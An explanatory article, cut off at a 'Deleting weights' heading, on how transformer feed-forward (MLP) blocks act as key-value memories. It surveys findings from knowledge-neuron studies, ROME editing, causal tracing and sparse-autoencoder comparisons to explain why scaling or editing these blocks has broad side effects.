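# Why editing the MLP blocks of a transformer is risky: feed-forward layers as key-value stores and the effects of scaling them

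## What does an MLP block do, and what does it mean to edit or scale one?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position on its own. Many papers call the MLP block a feed-forward layer, or FFN. MLP blocks contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these blocks work as a memory in which an input pattern selects stored entries and the block outputs a blend of them. Other researchers then began to change MLP blocks, sometimes to correct a single fact and sometimes to scale down a whole block.

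If an MLP block works as a key-value memory, editing or scaling it should be risky. The block would hold many associations in shared weights, so changing the whole block would affect all of them, and even a correction aimed at one association might disturb its neighbours. This argument could fail if the block does not store associations in any useful sense, or if the associations are far enough apart in the weights that changing one leaves the rest alone.

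### From text to word probabilities

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this vector starts the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total:

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

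*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added.

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model has to predict "Seattle" at the final "of", several tokens after "Space Needle". Attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, carry information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP block can use only the information already at its own position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. An intervention on an MLP block therefore affects the rest of the model only by changing the sum that every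 later block takes as input.

Blocks do not take in the raw residual stream. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, modern models normalise it before each block. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned multiplier and offset to each entry. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Either way the block's input has a standard size, however large the residual stream has grown. In this design nothing similar happens to the block's output, which goes into the sum at whatever size it has. (That asymmetry matters once somebody multiplies the output by a constant.)

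After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to normalise the final vector and multiply it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, so the result is a score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

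Since the unembedding is linear, Ferrando and colleagues write the logits as a sum with one term for each attention head, each MLP block and the starting vector. With the final normalisation included, this split is exact only if one treats the normalisation's divisor as fixed. An MLP block affects the prediction directly through its own term and indirectly by changing the input to later blocks.

### The block as a weighted sum

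The plain version of the block has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. In the middle sit the hidden neurons, usually about four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron i has a vector of input weights kᵢ and a vector of output weights vᵢ. The neuron takes the dot product of the block's input x with kᵢ, which is large when the two point in similar directions, and passes the result through a function f:

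mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

A common choice of f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The block then multiplies each vᵢ by its mᵢ and adds up the results:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ

Here kᵢ is the key vector, vᵢ the value vector and mᵢ the memory coefficient. (Most papers leave out the small constant "bias" terms, and so do these formulas.)

Suppose a toy block has three neurons with key vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and value vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃. For the input (2, 1), the dot products with the keys are 2, 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 1 and 0, so the block outputs 2v₁ + v₂. The third neuron adds nothing to the output for this input, but it would for some others.

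Real blocks are much larger. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 neurons per block, or 65,536 key-value pairs in all. A typical input gave 10% to 50% of the neurons in a block a non-zero coefficient, so a single token draws on hundreds of entries at once. An MLP block can activate as many entries as match the input, because its coefficients don't have to sum to a fixed total. In the older "neural memory" networks on which the comparison is based, a softmax forces them to sum to one.

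Attention also has keys and values, but it computes them anew from each prompt. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes these as dynamic, in contrast to the feed-forward block's keys and values, which are static parameters. A change to an MLP block's weights therefore applies to every prompt the model processes.

What one entry does to the prediction also has a compact form. In their 2022 paper, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, set normalisation aside and showed that adding mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of each token w by

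exp(e_w · mᵢvᵢ)

where e_w is that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. If e_w · vᵢ is 0.5 and the coefficient is 2, the factor is e, or about 2.7. The value vector fixes how the tokens score relative to one another, and the coefficient fixes how strongly those scores count for the input at hand.

The weighted sum is an identity that holds even for a block with random weights, so it doesn't show that the block stores memories. Whether the entries can be called memories depends on what the key vectors respond to and what the value vectors promote, which we can only learn from experiments.

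### The gated version in current models

Most current open-weight models use a slightly different block, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced under the name SwiGLU. It has three matrices:

MLP(x) = (SiLU(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU, which Shazeer calls Swish, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU blocks. Google's Gemma 2 uses a near-identical variant, GeGLU. To offset the extra matrix, Llama-style models widen the hidden layer by a factor of about 2.67 instead of 4, which keeps the number of parameters roughly the same.

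The weighted sum survives the change. The rows of W_down are the value vectors, and the memory coefficient becomes a product:

mᵢ = SiLU(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the neuron's weights in W_gate and W_up. Which of the two is the key is less clear, and the literature does not agree. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, take W_up as the keys and W_gate as a learned reweighting. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, give the name of key to the branch inside the SiLU and call the other one the gate. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), "key" means the coefficient mᵢ itself.

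A little evidence on how the branches differ comes from *STEM* (2026), which replaced each branch in turn with a lookup table that depends only on the current token. Replacing the up branch improved performance on downstream tasks, while replacing the gate branch hurt it. This suggests that the gate branch needs context, but it does little to settle which branch should be called the key. For a gated neuron, it is simplest to use "key vector" for the pair gᵢ and uᵢ, since the neuron fires strongly only when the input matches both in the right way.

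With ReLU a coefficient is never negative, but a gated neuron can have a strongly negative one when the input matches gᵢ but points away from uᵢ (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The block then subtracts the value vector, so the same entry can promote "Seattle" in one context and suppress it in another. Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of a value vector means nothing by itself. Saying that a value vector in a current model "stores Seattle" is therefore shorthand at best. Amplifying the whole block strengthens its subtractions as well as its additions.

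### Scaling, removing and editing

To scale a block is to multiply its output by a constant α. (In most writing about AI, "scaling" means training larger models; that is a different subject.) A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, a larger factor amplifies the block, and a factor between 0 and 1 suppresses it. Researchers also intervene in narrower ways:

| Intervention | What the block then adds to the residual stream | How long the change lasts |
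|---|---|---|
| Scaling the whole block | α Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ | As long as the multiplier runs; permanently if someone multiplies W_down by α and saves the result |
| Removing the block | Nothing (α = 0) | For one run if the program skips the block; permanently if someone deletes it |
| Changing single neurons | The same sum with a few terms altered | Usually one prompt or one generated text; permanently if someone rewrites the neurons' weights |
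| Correcting a weight matrix | Σᵢ mᵢ(vᵢ + a shift) | Permanently, until someone restores the old weights |

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) both scale whole blocks to make a model rely more on documents in its prompt and less on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights alone. *ParamMute* multiplies the hidden activations of selected blocks by a constant between 0 and 1, while *ReDeEP* multiplies the blocks' outputs. In principle these are the same operation, because multiplying every coefficient by α also multiplies their weighted sum by α.

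The interventions differ in how long they last. Sun and colleagues compute a hallucination score for each token as the model writes, and apply the multiplier (while turning up certain attention heads) only when the score passes a threshold, without changing the weights. Huang and colleagues keep the selected blocks suppressed and then train an adaptation module around them, so the behaviour of their finished system reflects both the multiplier and the further training.

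When an MLP block is removed, the token's residual stream still carries everything that attention and the earlier blocks have added, and only the removed block's contribution is missing. Jaiswal and colleagues dropped MLP blocks one layer at a time and, in separate runs, partially suppressed them by lowering α from 1.0 to 0.5 in steps.

Changing individual neurons allows finer control. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) identified a handful of neurons for each fact in BERT, an earlier transformer that fills in blanks. While the model answered a query about that fact, they either set those neurons' activations to zero or doubled them. The 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues uses a cruder variant to reduce toxic text, fixing ten coefficients in GPT-2 at the value 3. A neuron held at 3 contributes its value vector whatever the input, while a doubled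 neuron still stays inactive when the input doesn't match its key vector. These changes don't alter the stored weights, but Dai and colleagues also tried a permanent version, which they called knowledge surgery, in which they changed the neurons' parameters directly to update or erase facts.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known weight correction, ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing. ROME is a form of knowledge editing, the attempt to change a chosen fact in a model's weights while leaving everything else as it was. It alters the output matrix of one MLP block in the middle of the model so that, for example, the model outputs "Paris" as the location of the Space Needle. The correction is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. For a block with 4,096 neurons and a residual stream of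 1,024 dimensions, 5,120 numbers determine a change to about 4.2 million weights. The edit generally moves every value vector in the block along the same line, some much further than others.

### Two meanings of "key"

ROME also introduced a second meaning of "key", which is easy to confuse with the key vector. To edit a fact about the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues run the model on texts that end with that name and record the activations of all the hidden neurons in the chosen block at the name's last token. They average these activations over texts with different random openings, so that the result reflects the subject and not one particular sentence. This average is the edit key, which in the notation above is the whole list of coefficients (m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) that a subject produces.

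A key vector, by contrast, belongs to one neuron, is part of the model's weights, and has the same length as the residual stream's width. An edit key has one number per neuron and is computed only when the model processes text. "Value" also has a different meaning in ROME, where the value paired with an edit key is the block's entire output rather than a single vᵢ. Meng and colleagues state that their view differs from the per-neuron view of Geva and colleagues, and that their keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.

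The difference affects how strongly we can claim that facts share storage. If each neuron is one entry, an association could in principle have a few neurons to itself, and we could measure sharing by counting the neurons two facts have in common. If a fact is instead a pattern of activation across all the neurons, every fact in the block passes through the same output matrix, and two facts are separate only to the extent that their edit keys point in different directions. Some interference between facts is then normal, but its size still has to be measured.

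## What do the keys and values in a feed-forward layer contain?

One can find out what a key vector responds to by searching a large body of text for the passages that activate its neuron most strongly, then asking people what those passages have in common. Geva and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper with a 247-million-parameter language model trained on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with a little over 100 million tokens. They randomly chose ten neurons from each of the 16 layers, 160 in all. For each neuron, they checked every prefix of every training sentence (its first token, its first two tokens, and so on) and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest memory coefficient.

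Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 texts, one student per key. They described any pattern that at least three of the texts shared. They labelled it "shallow" if it was a matter of wording, such as a repeated last word, and "semantic" if it was a matter of topic. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted at least one. Some of the keys looked like this:

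| Layer | What the trigger texts share | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They end in "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | They are about the military and end in "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 10 | Something or someone is part of a group | Semantic |
| 13 | They break off inside a range of times, such as opening hours | Semantic |
| 16 | They are about television shows | Semantic |

Shallow patterns are dominant in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns in layers 10 to 16. A second test, done on 1,600 keys without human judgement, supports this. Deleting the last token of a trigger text changed the memory coefficient more than deleting the first. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with keys there responding more to topic than to wording.

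The keys do pick out recognisable things, at least when they activate most strongly, but those cases are a small fraction of the positions where a neuron fires. The students saw 25 positions per neuron, while an average neuron must fire at some ten million or more in the training text, since at least a tenth of a block's neurons fire on a typical input.

### What the values predict

If key and value work as a pair, the value vector should promote whatever tends to follow the key's pattern. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix to rank the whole vocabulary, and checked whether the top-ranked token was the word that followed the key's strongest trigger text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the rate of agreement rose from layer 11 and reached 3.5%.

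The 3.5% rate is nearly 9,000 times that of random guessing, which would be right 0.0004% of the time with a vocabulary of about 268,000 words. The test is also strict, because only one exact word after one particular text counts as correct. Still, more than 96% of the pairs failed it even in the best layer.

A less strict test took the 100 value vectors that gave their top token the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's 50 strongest trigger texts continued with the predicted word. The best matches are stock phrases. One value vector in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92% of its key's trigger texts continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". Another, in layer 16, promotes "line" after texts like "one ship of the". A much weaker match is a vector that promotes "jail", which is the next word in only 4% of its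 key's trigger texts.

The values in the lower layers may still hold information despite their near-zero agreement. For example, a value vector in layer 3 might hold something that only layer 4 can use. The method could miss this because it assumes that every layer writes in the same coordinates as the final one, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive.

### A block's output is a blend

Suppose two entries are active at once. The first gives Paris a score of 3, London 2 and Rome 0, and the second gives Rome 3, London 2 and Paris 0. The scores add up to 4 for London and 3 for each of the others, so the block promotes London most, although neither entry ranks it first.

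A feed-forward block's top token usually differs from the top token of every one of its value vectors. Geva and colleagues tested this on 4,000 text fragments that the model had not trained on, and found such a difference in at least about 68% of cases in every layer. When at least one value vector did match the block, the word to predict was often a very common one such as "the" or "of" (60% of those cases), or the input was shorter than five tokens (43%). They suggest that single neurons may store very frequent patterns, while all other patterns require a combination of neurons.

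The model then adds the block's output to the residual stream. In most cases the stream's top token stays the same. When it changes, it usually changes to a third token, a compromise between the two predictions, and rarely to the block's own top token.

This makes it hard to change a single memory. In the toy example, the first entry ranks Paris first, but deleting it changes the winner from London to Rome. An editor looking for a "London entry" would not find one. Both entries also contribute to blends for other inputs, where the effect of deleting them is unknown until someone measures it.

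### Values as promoted concepts

The 2022 follow-up examined the 30 highest-ranked tokens of each value vector instead of looking for one exact next word. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 vectors from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2, and graduate students again looked for patterns, this time ones shared by at least four of the tokens. One vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "where", and a third promotes units and quantities such as "kg", "percent" and "yards". The Wikipedia model had vectors for pronouns, for adverbs like "largely" and "rapidly", and for groups of people ("policymakers", "geneticists", "Ohioans").

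In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens fitted some concept, and in GPT-2, 37% did. People are good at seeing patterns in lists of words, so the study also included random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones. For these, the figures were 22.7% and 16%. The difference was proportionally larger for semantic concepts alone. In GPT-2, the annotators assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens to a semantic concept, against 4% for the random ones. The figures for the real vectors may be too low, because some patterns, such as the paper's example of villages in Europe near rivers, are very hard to spot in a list without context.

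The outputs of whole blocks were much harder to interpret than single value vectors. Excluding concepts made up of punctuation and common function words, only 19.7% of the outputs' top tokens fitted a concept in the Wikipedia model, and 11.8% in GPT-2. A scaling factor α multiplies the whole output, so nobody can tell from inspecting it which concepts a given α will strengthen.

The same paper found that blocks work mostly by raising tokens' scores. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the researchers took the ten largest contributions in a block and looked at cases where a token rose to first place and stayed there. The strongest single contribution to that token averaged 8.5 logits, which, ignoring normalisation, multiplies its unnormalised probability by about 4,900. Tokens that lost first place received contributions that averaged close to zero, and mostly lost it because other tokens overtook them.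 In the last few layers, however, contributions strongly raise some scores and strongly lower others. Most of these extreme contributions come from under 2% of the value vectors. These vectors are hard to describe as memories, because they promote either very rare or very common tokens and are mainly active when the input is very short or the next token is easy to guess.

Turning up a value vector and checking for the expected result is a better test of its label than reading the vector. In the experiment on toxic text, turning up ten hand-picked "safe" value vectors cut the share of toxic continuations on 1,225 provocative prompts from 58.5% to 30.8%, so the labels do carry some information about what the vectors cause. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 21.7 to 25.3, even though the intervention changed only ten entries. Ten vectors chosen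 with an automatic toxicity scorer had smaller effects on both measures, with 52.7% toxic continuations and a perplexity of 23.8.

### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

Much of the field has since moved away from reading neurons directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry, or "feature", has a single meaning. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input through a wider and sparser hidden layer. Both methods require extra training and introduce errors, so they are worthwhile only if the original neurons are harder to interpret.

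Ye and colleagues checked this in October 2025 by treating the neurons themselves as features and running them through SAEBench, a benchmark built for autoencoders. They covered five models. One of the tests has a language model read texts on which a feature fires, write a description, and then use that description to predict which of 14 new texts will make it fire. The scores for the middle layers of two models were as follows:

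| Source of the features | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Neurons, keeping the ten strongest per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The ten strongest neurons score within 0.01 of the autoencoder. This is somewhat less impressive because untrained neurons already score 0.679 in Gemma (bottom row), and the full set of trained neurons scores only 0.03 higher.

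Another test in the benchmark, more directly relevant to editing, measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as the capital of Japan, without changing others, such as its continent. In Gemma, the intervention changed the intended attribute with a probability of 0.002 using autoencoder features and 0.012 using neurons. The other attributes stayed the same with probabilities of 0.985 and 0.952, but this is weak evidence of precision because an intervention that does almost nothing will also leave them unchanged. Being able to describe a feature therefore does not guarantee being able to use it to change an answer.

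One of the researchers then read the top ten texts for 50 features from each source without knowing which source they came from. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons, 35 of the autoencoder features, and 23 of the transcoder features. The neurons can therefore fairly be described as "nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoders", but this mostly means that both are hard to interpret. In the 2020 study, every key had a pattern. However, that study required a pattern to appear in only three of 25 texts, and its model was smaller and had simpler blocks. Nobody has run the two protocols side by side, so how much each difference contributes to the gap is unknown.

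Neurons did worse in other comparisons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 50 random neurons with 50 autoencoder features by hand and found the neurons significantly less interpretable, typically because they fired in several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 neurons and 100 features gave the same result.

The more recent *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) partly reconciles these findings. It treats each gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. On an automated interpretability test using only the texts that activated them most strongly, neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features. They scored noticeably worse when the texts were sampled from the whole range of activation. A neuron can therefore seem to represent one concept in its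 top texts but respond to a mixture at other activation levels, and an edit to its weights affects those responses too.

They also looked for neurons that stand for particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 common ones. The best-matching transcoder feature really did fire on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best-matching neuron in close to none. (The stock-phrase neurons in the old Wikipedia model came from the 100 most confident of 65,536, so the two findings don't conflict.)

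### One neuron, several patterns

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it fires on several unrelated things. The 2020 paper already contained an example in layer 5, where most of the top texts for one key end in the word "press". They include texts about players who press a button, a company that gets bad press and a wrestler who performs a "Gorilla press". Another top text doesn't contain the word but is about news.

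Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a case in which several such neurons work together. When they asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 fired on that word. One also fires on "transparent", another on various colours and the word "color", and the third on the similar-sounding "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of the three represents red alone, but the first two together write a direction that helps the model predict "red". Two transcoder features that did isolate the colour were each approximately a weighted sum of about four neurons. Suppressing the first neuron to weaken "red" would presumably weaken "transparent" as well, though they did not test that.

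Even a single neuron's weights may combine several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) observe in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that a vector with one clear concept gives extreme scores to a few tokens and unremarkable scores to the rest. Kurtosis measures how strongly the scores follow this pattern. The method searches near a neuron's weight vector for a direction whose scores have higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It records that direction, masks its strongest tokens to avoid finding it again, and repeats the search 50 times.

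To check the results, they had a language model write texts matching each direction's description and tested whether those texts made the neuron fire more strongly than neutral ones. This held for 71% of the directions in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 25% for a random baseline, but for only 46% in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 17%. Removing one direction from a neuron's weights weakened its response to that concept without changing its other responses. This suggests that very fine edits may be possible and that a whole neuron is often too coarse a target.

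Other researchers look for meaning in groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) factorises a block's activations into sets of neurons that tend to fire together and treats each set as one feature. If such groups represent concepts, most neurons belong to several groups, which is close to the idea that facts share weights within one matrix.

### Much of the content is not facts

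Few of the examples so far are facts like "the Space Needle is in Seattle". The annotators used the labels "shallow", "semantic", "syntactic" and "names". A vector that promotes coffee, tea and soda encodes a topic, and one that promotes "part" after "in large" encodes the end of a phrase. Linking factual recall to MLP blocks requires experiments that start from a fact and search for its source, as the work on knowledge neurons and causal tracing does.

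The same blocks also hold a good deal of grammar. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They replaced the activations of all but about 200 MLP neurons with their averages, and the model's preference for the right verb form remained almost intact. MLP blocks do arithmetic too. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in the same model to 28 neurons in layer 18. Building on that work, Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match those neurons, and accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

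Some neurons also carry out a step that many facts have in common. Arora and colleagues gave a chat version of the same Llama model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced which neurons mattered. For the Dallas question they found 257, and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. A neuron in the "Dallas" group fires mainly on Houston, though, and one that helps the model to say "Austin" fires on words ending in "un". The most influential neuron in the group that prompts the model to name a capital is in layer 23. By rescaling that single neuron, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in a majority of the 50 questions. The neuron doesn't hold any particular capital, so adjusting it to correct what the model says about Texas would also change the answers for many other states.

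## What ties factual recall to MLP blocks?

Researchers who study factual recall usually start with a prompt the model completes correctly. They then change something inside the network and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises or falls. These changes range from switching off a few neurons to deleting most of the weights in every MLP block.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues used the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden neurons in each MLP block. They put each of 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, into about nine fill-in-the-blank prompts ("The capital of Ireland is ___") to find the neurons that contribute most to the right answer at the position of the blank.

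The most active neurons are a poor choice, because many of them are active whatever the fact. Dai and colleagues instead raised a neuron's coefficient from zero to its usual value in 20 equal steps, and measured at each step how steeply the probability P of the right answer was changing:

attribution of neuron i = mᵢ × (average of ∂P/∂mᵢ over the 20 steps)

This is approximately how much the probability of the right answer would fall if someone switched off neuron i and kept all the other neurons fixed.

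For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution scores were at least a fifth of the highest. To drop neurons that merely react to the wording, it kept only those that passed for most of the prompts about the same fact. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. That number depends partly on the settings, since the paper adjusted what counted as "most" for each relation until the average was between two and five, so it doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in four neurons.

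Setting the selected neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed it by less than 2%. These are relative changes, so a right answer with a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36 and might well remain the model's top prediction. Dai and colleagues had picked these neurons for their effect on that probability, which makes the drop less surprising.

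Testing the neurons on fresh text is more convincing, because that text wasn't used to select them. Dai and colleagues collected passages from the web and masked a word in each. The neurons for a fact averaged an activation of 0.485 when the passage contained both the subject and the (masked) answer, but only 0.019 when it contained the subject without the answer. Activation also depended on the wording, as the neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence that calls Dublin the capital and 1.27 on one that calls it perhaps the most iconic destination in Ireland.

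Anyone editing these neurons also needs to know how many facts share them. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The sharing is therefore mostly between facts with the same relation, at least among the few neurons that pass the selection.

In the knowledge surgery mentioned earlier, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of a fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's. They left out neurons that at least 10% of the facts with the same relation also used. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. They also tried to erase whole relations by setting 20 of the model's 36,864 value vectors to zero. For places of work, perplexity rose from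 58 to 140 on the erased relation and by about 10%, from 138 to 152, on all the others. For places of birth, it roughly doubled on the erased relation and rose by only 1% on the others.

### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They gave BERT sentences like "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is right and "that" is wrong, and looked for the neurons behind the choice. They found the same neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and a second neuron for most pairings with "this" or "that". By the method's standards, these two neurons hold grammatical number in BERT. They are in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

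When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, BERT gave less probability to "these" and "those", and also to "two", "both" and "several", which weren't used to find the neuron. It also gave less to "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is fine) but usually comes before plural nouns. They conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

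The interventions also rarely changed the model's answer. Switching off the number neurons flipped at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP weights store patterns of word use, and that calling these patterns "knowledge" is a mistake.

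Part of this dispute is about whether to call what an MLP block stores "knowledge". If scaling a block makes a model worse at naming capitals, the harm is the same whether the block stored knowledge or a pattern of word use. The objection also doesn't undermine the measured effect, which Niu and colleagues reproduced for grammar. A few MLP neurons can shift the probability of a particular answer far more than others do. But the neurons that pass the test can't all be specialised for facts, and changing a handful of them seldom changes the answer. This could be because the same information is spread over many more neurons, or because other parts of the model can supply it. Either way, an intervention has to reach well beyond the few highest-ranked neurons to change a fact reliably.

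### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for whole regions of the network instead of single neurons. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the program records every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal variation among token vectors, so the model mostly fails.
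3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the program puts back one recorded state, at one layer and one position, and lets the model carry on from there.

The "indirect effect" of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts that the model recalled correctly, the right answer's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. A state that fully restored the clean probability would therefore have an average indirect effect of about 18.6 percentage points.

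Restoring a single residual-stream vector near the end of the prompt repaired much of the damage, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. Meng and colleagues also found a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject, where restoring one vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. In GPT-2 a token can't draw on later tokens, so the computation at "Needle" can't be specific to the question, because the words that ask for a location come afterward.

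Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the end of the prompt, restoring attention outputs had the larger effect. They therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject as the model processes its name, and that attention in higher layers later copies the relevant information to the position where the model answers.

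A further test supports the role of the MLP blocks in factual recall. Meng and colleagues restored a residual-stream vector at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so the blocks could not respond to the restored vector. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recall the fact. Restoring vectors in higher layers still did, presumably because those vectors already contained what the MLP blocks had added. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no such difference.

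Knowledge neurons are mostly in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing points to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Niu and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but both results may be right because they come from different models and different token positions. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where BERT has to produce the answer, while causal tracing found the middle-layer effect in GPT-2 XL at the subject.

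### How local is the early site?

The 6.6-point peak comes from restoring the outputs of ten consecutive MLP blocks at once, in a group centred on layer 17. Meng and colleagues restored blocks in groups because restoring one at a time generally had a negligible effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares this procedure with restoring the same blocks individually and adding up their effects. Restoring them together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher, and the peak for single blocks was fairly weak. Restoring groups thus makes the site look sharper than it is. The larger combined effect also means that the blocks depend on one another, as they would if each one built on what the previous ones had added.

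The average over 1,000 facts also hides differences between individual facts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly matters. For some low-confidence answers, no group of MLP blocks is decisive at the subject's tokens. Niu and colleagues report that many facts lack a clean division between an early MLP site and a late attention site, and that the division disappears when they trace grammar instead of facts.

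There is also a problem with what a successful repair means. The noise hides which subject the prompt is about, so anything that carries the subject's identity forward will help to restore the answer. The MLP outputs at "Needle" might contain the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They might also only establish that these tokens name the Space Needle, with some later component looking up the city. Both would give a high score in causal tracing. Other work makes the first option more plausible: Hernandez and colleagues (2023) could decode facts about a subject from its residual-stream vector with a simple linear map. Even so, causal tracing is a measurement of activations and doesn't directly show which weights hold a fact. (Whether it at least tells an editor which layer to change is a separate question, and the answer is mostly no.)

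### Deleting weights

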